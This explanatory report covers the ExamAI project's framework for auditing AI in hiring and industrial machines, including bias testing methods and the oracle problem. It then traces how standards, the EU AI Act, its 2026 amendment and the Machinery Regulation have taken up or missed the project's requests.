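Although the law is the obvious place to find criteria, legal rules rarely contain anything a tester can measure. Waltl and Becker show this with Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, age, disability and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these characteristics.

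To turn this into a test, a team has to decide which applicants are comparable and what counts as less favourable. Suppose a man and a woman submit otherwise identical applications, and a system gives him 71 points and her 69. If the employer invites everyone with at least 70 points, only the man gets an interview. If the cutoff is 60, both do, and it is debatable whether the two-point difference is a disadvantage in itself. The AGG sets no tolerance for such differences. It also permits unequal treatment in some cases, such as when a characteristic is a genuine and decisive requirement of the job, so a test that reports every difference would report some lawful ones.

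The auditor can see from the outputs, at level 5, that the unequal treatment is a clear violation, but not what caused it. The cause may be a requirement to find people who resemble the current staff, training data from recruiters who preferred men, or a mistake in the information the system received about the woman. An auditor investigating a past decision therefore has to work back through the other levels. Developers who want to prevent discrimination have to set requirements at all five levels before the system goes into use, although they cannot foresee every situation.

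Waltl and Becker conclude that legal and technical requirements do not correspond one to one, and that computer scientists cannot resolve the mismatch alone. They advise teams to document every decision they make when interpreting a legal rule and to review those decisions regularly. They also see some value in vague laws, which create legal uncertainty but leave room for innovation and for fairness in individual cases. They found similar room for interpretation in the draft EU AI Act.

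A narrower law makes auditing easier. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Lam and colleagues used the law to derive criteria that should let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion, mostly by checking evidence of how the company tested its system. But confirming that a company tested for bias properly does not establish that every rejection was lawful.

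### When nobody knows the right answer

A test also needs a way to tell whether an output is correct. Software testers call this an oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. The chatbot's answers can often be checked, since the personnel department can look up how many days of leave an employee has. Decisions about whom to interview usually have no oracle. Two experienced recruiters may disagree, and the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Waltl and Becker warn that people who propose ordinary software tests for AI often overlook this problem.

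The company with the CV screener dealt with this problem by treating its employees' ratings as correct. Precision and recall therefore measure how closely the screener matches those ratings, including any prejudices they reflect.

Hauer describes several bias tests that don't require knowing the correct answer for each case. In metamorphic testing, the tester states how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, if two applicants differ only in sex and years of experience, the more experienced one should score at least as high as the other. In differential testing, the tester gives the same applications to two systems, or to a system and human experts, and examines the cases where they disagree. This saves work because people need to judge only those cases, but it misses any bias the two share.

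Such tests can reveal discrimination, but passing them does not prove that a system is free of it. When a system fails, testers need an oracle to tell whether one group scored too low or the other too high. Testers also need to know the applicants' sex, age or origin, which data protection law may prevent them from using. They may have to invent applicants instead, who might not resemble the real ones.

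### An untried framework

Waltl and Becker acknowledge that their audit rests on many assumptions that nobody had yet evaluated in practice. They developed the framework from scientific literature, with the personnel use cases in mind. They recommend working with companies to apply it to real cases, after everyone involved has agreed on how to judge the result, including the time and resources the audit takes.

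Becker and Waltl (2022) presented the framework to an international audience in *Auditing and Testing AI*, a ten-page conference paper. No trial or detailed criticism of the framework seems to have been published since, although a company could have used it without saying so. By contrast, *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), by other researchers, presents an approach to auditing machine learning systems that is based on pilots. In 2024, *Auditing of AI* still found no well-established standards for AI audits and named combining existing tools into holistic procedures as a task for future research.

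The hypothetical examples show how an auditor might use the five levels, but in each one the staff find the cause. Researchers could test the framework by giving several auditors the same recruitment system with known faults, letting only some of them use the framework, and comparing how many faults each group found and how long each group took.

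## What did ExamAI ask of standards bodies and lawmakers, and what came of it?

An auditor working through ExamAI's 75 questions needs to know which answers are good enough. European product law usually leaves such details to voluntary technical standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one cited in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that the product complies with the matching law. German liability law also counts compliance with standards in a manufacturer's favour.

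In July 2021, Becker and colleagues reviewed the standards then in force or in preparation for AI at work. They found no clear instructions for using AI safely, legally and without discrimination in factories or personnel departments, and too little on how to test such systems.

### Where AI belongs in the machine standards

Machine safety standards come in three types. Type A standards apply to machines in general, and the only one is ISO 12100, on assessing and reducing risks. Each Type B standard covers one safety aspect or protective device that many machines share, such as the safety-related parts of a control system. Type C standards, which matter most in practice, each set detailed requirements for one group of machines, such as industrial trucks.

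Ideally, each type C standard would explain how to use AI in its kind of machine. But the EU's Machinery Directive alone had 421 of them, about four-fifths of all its harmonised standards, and Becker and colleagues thought extending them in the short term was impossible. They considered revising the 104 type B standards more realistic. A single change to a standard on control systems could apply to robots, trucks and presses.

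For software, ISO 12100 refers engineers to IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. Several type B standards derive from IEC 61508. It is not a harmonised standard, but manufacturers often use it when no harmonised one fits. It defines four safety integrity levels. The more severe and probable the harm, the higher the required level and the less often the safety function may fail.

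The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a way of dealing with faults. One part describes it as a very efficient way to predict and correct them, but the table of techniques in another part makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest level and lists it as not recommended at the other three. Neither part helps a manufacturer show that a learned model will recognise a worker in front of a vehicle.

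ExamAI's Fraunhofer researchers wanted to accept a learned model if tests showed that dangerous failures were rare enough. Becker and colleagues thought this change would have to start in IEC 61508 and might require redefining the safety integrity levels. They expected ISO 12100 to need no revision. A 2021 technical report had concluded that the standard's method also works for machines with embedded AI, as long as the AI performs only individual tasks.

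### What standards bodies have published since

Several of the documents that were unfinished in 2021 are now available.

| Document | Subject | Stage in July 2021 | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Committee draft | November 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Preparatory | June 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Preparatory | December 2023 |
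| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Proposal | January 2024 |
| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Draft | January 2025 |

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its work with AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A certifier can check whether a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers only the company's management system and doesn't establish that the recruitment software it sells treats women and men equally.

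Becker and colleagues had asked for more attention to fairness, non-discrimination and data protection in the standards for software quality and testing. ISO/IEC 25059 partly meets this request by adding qualities such as transparency, robustness and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks to the existing quality model. It sets no thresholds, so a team still has to choose its own fairness measure and decide what result is acceptable.

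ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals most directly with the gap in IEC 61508. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing functional safety standards. The second does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find other methods to achieve them. For the third class, no such methods are known. The classes help a manufacturer see how difficult the safety argument will be, but a technical report contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a technical specification, TS 22440, which is meant to contain them.

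### The delayed European standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

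Five years after the review, its main finding still largely holds for personnel software. Suppliers can now follow a European standard for quality management, but they have no harmonised standard for measuring bias in their products.

### Requirements without test methods

When Saarland University's lawyers began their analysis for ExamAI, they had to work with laws written for other purposes. Becker and colleagues list anti-discrimination, labour, privacy, contract and competition law, and the civil code. All of these still apply alongside the AI Act, so an employer whose software meets every technical requirement of the Act can still lose a discrimination case.

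The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained specific requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy and robustness. The ExamAI team complained that it provided no methods for testing whether a system met them.

The final Act, from 2024, only partly resolves this. Article 9 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. This fits ExamAI's view that a learned component needs a statistical target, but each supplier has to set its own. Lawmakers also added a paragraph to Article 15 that requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but sets no deadline.

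### What the Act requires of personnel software

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI tools for employment and managing workers as high-risk, with CV-sorting software as its example. Leando (2025), a German portal for vocational trainers and examiners, summarises the duties of suppliers of these systems. They must manage risks, ensure the quality of their data, write technical documentation and log events during operation. They must also inform the organisations that use the system, make human oversight possible, and make the system adequately accurate, robust and secure.

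Most of ExamAI's seven personnel cases are probably high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, which includes the personality assessment and very likely the background check. It also covers systems used to decide on promotion and dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. Systems that assign gig work would often qualify because they allocate tasks this way, and the factory route planner might too, if it treated forklift drivers differently because of how they drive. The chatbot that answers questions about leave is probably not high-risk, and its supplier mainly has to make sure employees know they are dealing with a machine.

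Becker and colleagues' list of relevant standards included a European specification for software that detects emotions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety reasons. The supplier of a video interview tool therefore can't add a score for how nervous an applicant looked, though the tool may still assess the applicant's answers.

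Under Article 43, suppliers of personnel software may assess their own compliance through an internal procedure, without an outside body. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which outside assessment bodies play a role. Waltl and Becker rated self-assessment as the least credible form of audit. The lack of harmonised standards makes this worse, because the company also chooses the threshold its product must meet.

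The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the date for personnel systems to 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council justified the change partly by the late standards and by delays in setting up national authorities.

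Some systems will be exempt even after that date. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A job applicant in 2029 could therefore still encounter recruitment software that nobody has had to assess under the Act. Frequent updates may limit this exemption in practice, depending on which changes the authorities consider significant.

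Another amendment removes an obstacle to fairness testing. Suppliers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Parliament and the Council have now extended this permission to employers who use such systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. An employer who suspects that a screening tool disadvantages applicants of a certain origin now has a clearer legal basis for checking.

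### AI safety functions in machines

The Commission's 2021 draft rules for machinery would have required an outside body to check every AI system that performs a safety function. Becker and colleagues attributed this to the lack of experience with such systems. Lawmakers narrowed the rule in the final Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the old directive on 20 January 2027. It now covers only safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer of such a component must have it assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

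The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning on the factory floor. It may not cover a model that the manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged, although most of the difficulties ExamAI's researchers described apply to that kind too.

The regulation also sets technical requirements. Self-evolving machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. These requirements limit what a machine may do when its model is wrong, which was also part of the Fraunhofer team's safety argument, but they do not specify how often the model may be wrong.

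Before the 2026 amendment, machines with AI safety components were also going to fall directly under the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so manufacturers would have faced two overlapping laws. The amendment removes most of the overlap by moving machinery to a part of the Act whose products follow their own sectoral rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these will apply from 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which are also unfinished.

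The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to AI systems that their supplier intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only optimise performance or check quality in ways unrelated to safety do not count. Of ExamAI's four production cases, the vehicle that hits a worker is the clearest example of a safety function, provided that its brakes depend on the model. If a conventional light barrier stops the vehicle and the model only plans a smoother route, the stricter rules would probably not apply. They would also not apply to the cobot that installs a compressor incorrectly, unless the mistake endangered somebody.

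### The policy briefs

ExamAI's brief on personnel management made four requests: room for experiments, better skills, more legal certainty, and certification and standards.

The AI regulatory sandbox, in which a supplier develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it, is the closest match to ExamAI's request for experiments. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. In May 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur (Germany's federal network regulator), the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry began a seven-month pilot. *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“*, by ZEVEDI, a Hessian research centre for responsible digitalisation, describes the results.

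Two companies from the medical device sector took part in the sandbox pilot. Their products were at an early stage and the companies had no test data they could lawfully use, so nobody tested the systems technically. Most of the work concerned the overlap between the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law. At the end, each company received a report with recommendations and a roadmap. The pilot helped the authorities learn how to run a sandbox, but it produced little evidence about how to test AI, and none about recruitment software or cobots.

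ZEVEDI recommends choosing cases in which the legal uncertainty also matters to other companies and an ordinary law firm could not easily resolve it. A supplier of recruitment software that wanted to know which fairness threshold satisfies the Act would be a good candidate. The system should be advanced enough to test, but not so finished that the supplier can no longer change it. The deadline for member states to open their sandboxes has moved from August 2026 to August 2027. The 2026 amendment also lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in machinery outside a sandbox, once they have adopted rules for such tests.

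From February 2025, the AI Act required suppliers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 amendment weakened this to a duty to take measures that promote such literacy. Parliament and the Council argued that a strict obligation did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones.

Legal certainty has improved in one respect, because companies can now look up whether their type of system is high-risk. But changing the dates days before the deadline penalised companies that had prepared on time. Germany also took a long time to settle who would enforce the rules. The need for a national law was obvious from 2024, yet the government's draft dates from September 2025. ZEVEDI reports that the draft names the Bundesnetzagentur as the market surveillance authority, though others, such as the financial regulator, could be responsible for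 particular products. The authorities of the German states traditionally supervise machines.

ExamAI's request for certification has had the least effect on the law. Personnel software does not legally need an outside certificate, and most of the standards a certifier would use are missing.

ExamAI's work on production led to the policy paper on assurance cases by Adler and Klaes. The AI Act requires risk management and extensive technical documentation, and an assurance case could organise much of this material. But neither the Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to present an assurance case. The Commission could still require one in the rules for machinery that apply from 2028.

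### Did the project influence any of this?

A notice by KAN recommending the final report is the clearest sign that ExamAI reached people who work on standards. KAN includes representatives of employers, trade unions, the state, the accident insurers and the standards institute DIN, so the notice addressed a relevant audience. But it does not endorse particular recommendations or mention any standard changed because of them.

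Given the timing, ExamAI probably did not have a large influence on the main features of the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already classified recruitment software as high-risk, allowed its suppliers to assess themselves and provided for regulatory sandboxes. ExamAI published its standards review three months later and its policy briefs at the end of the project. The Act's requirement that every member state set up a sandbox is also enough to explain the German pilot.

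ExamAI may have influenced later details, such as the paragraph about benchmarks in Article 15 or the international work on functional safety. Showing this would require a citation, a submission to a consultation, or committee minutes recording that somebody put forward the project's results. A similar idea in the final text is weak evidence, because many other groups were making the same points.

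One of them was Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI"), a project in North Rhine-Westphalia led by the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. Its researchers also worked on testing AI systems and published an assessment catalogue in 2021. *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* (Headecke, Mock and colleagues) describes the project's testing tools and a platform for using them. DIN and Germany's federal office for information security were partners, which gave the project a more direct route into standardisation than ExamAI had. If a German proposal for an AI standard resembles the advice of both projects, the resemblance alone cannot show which one it drew on.
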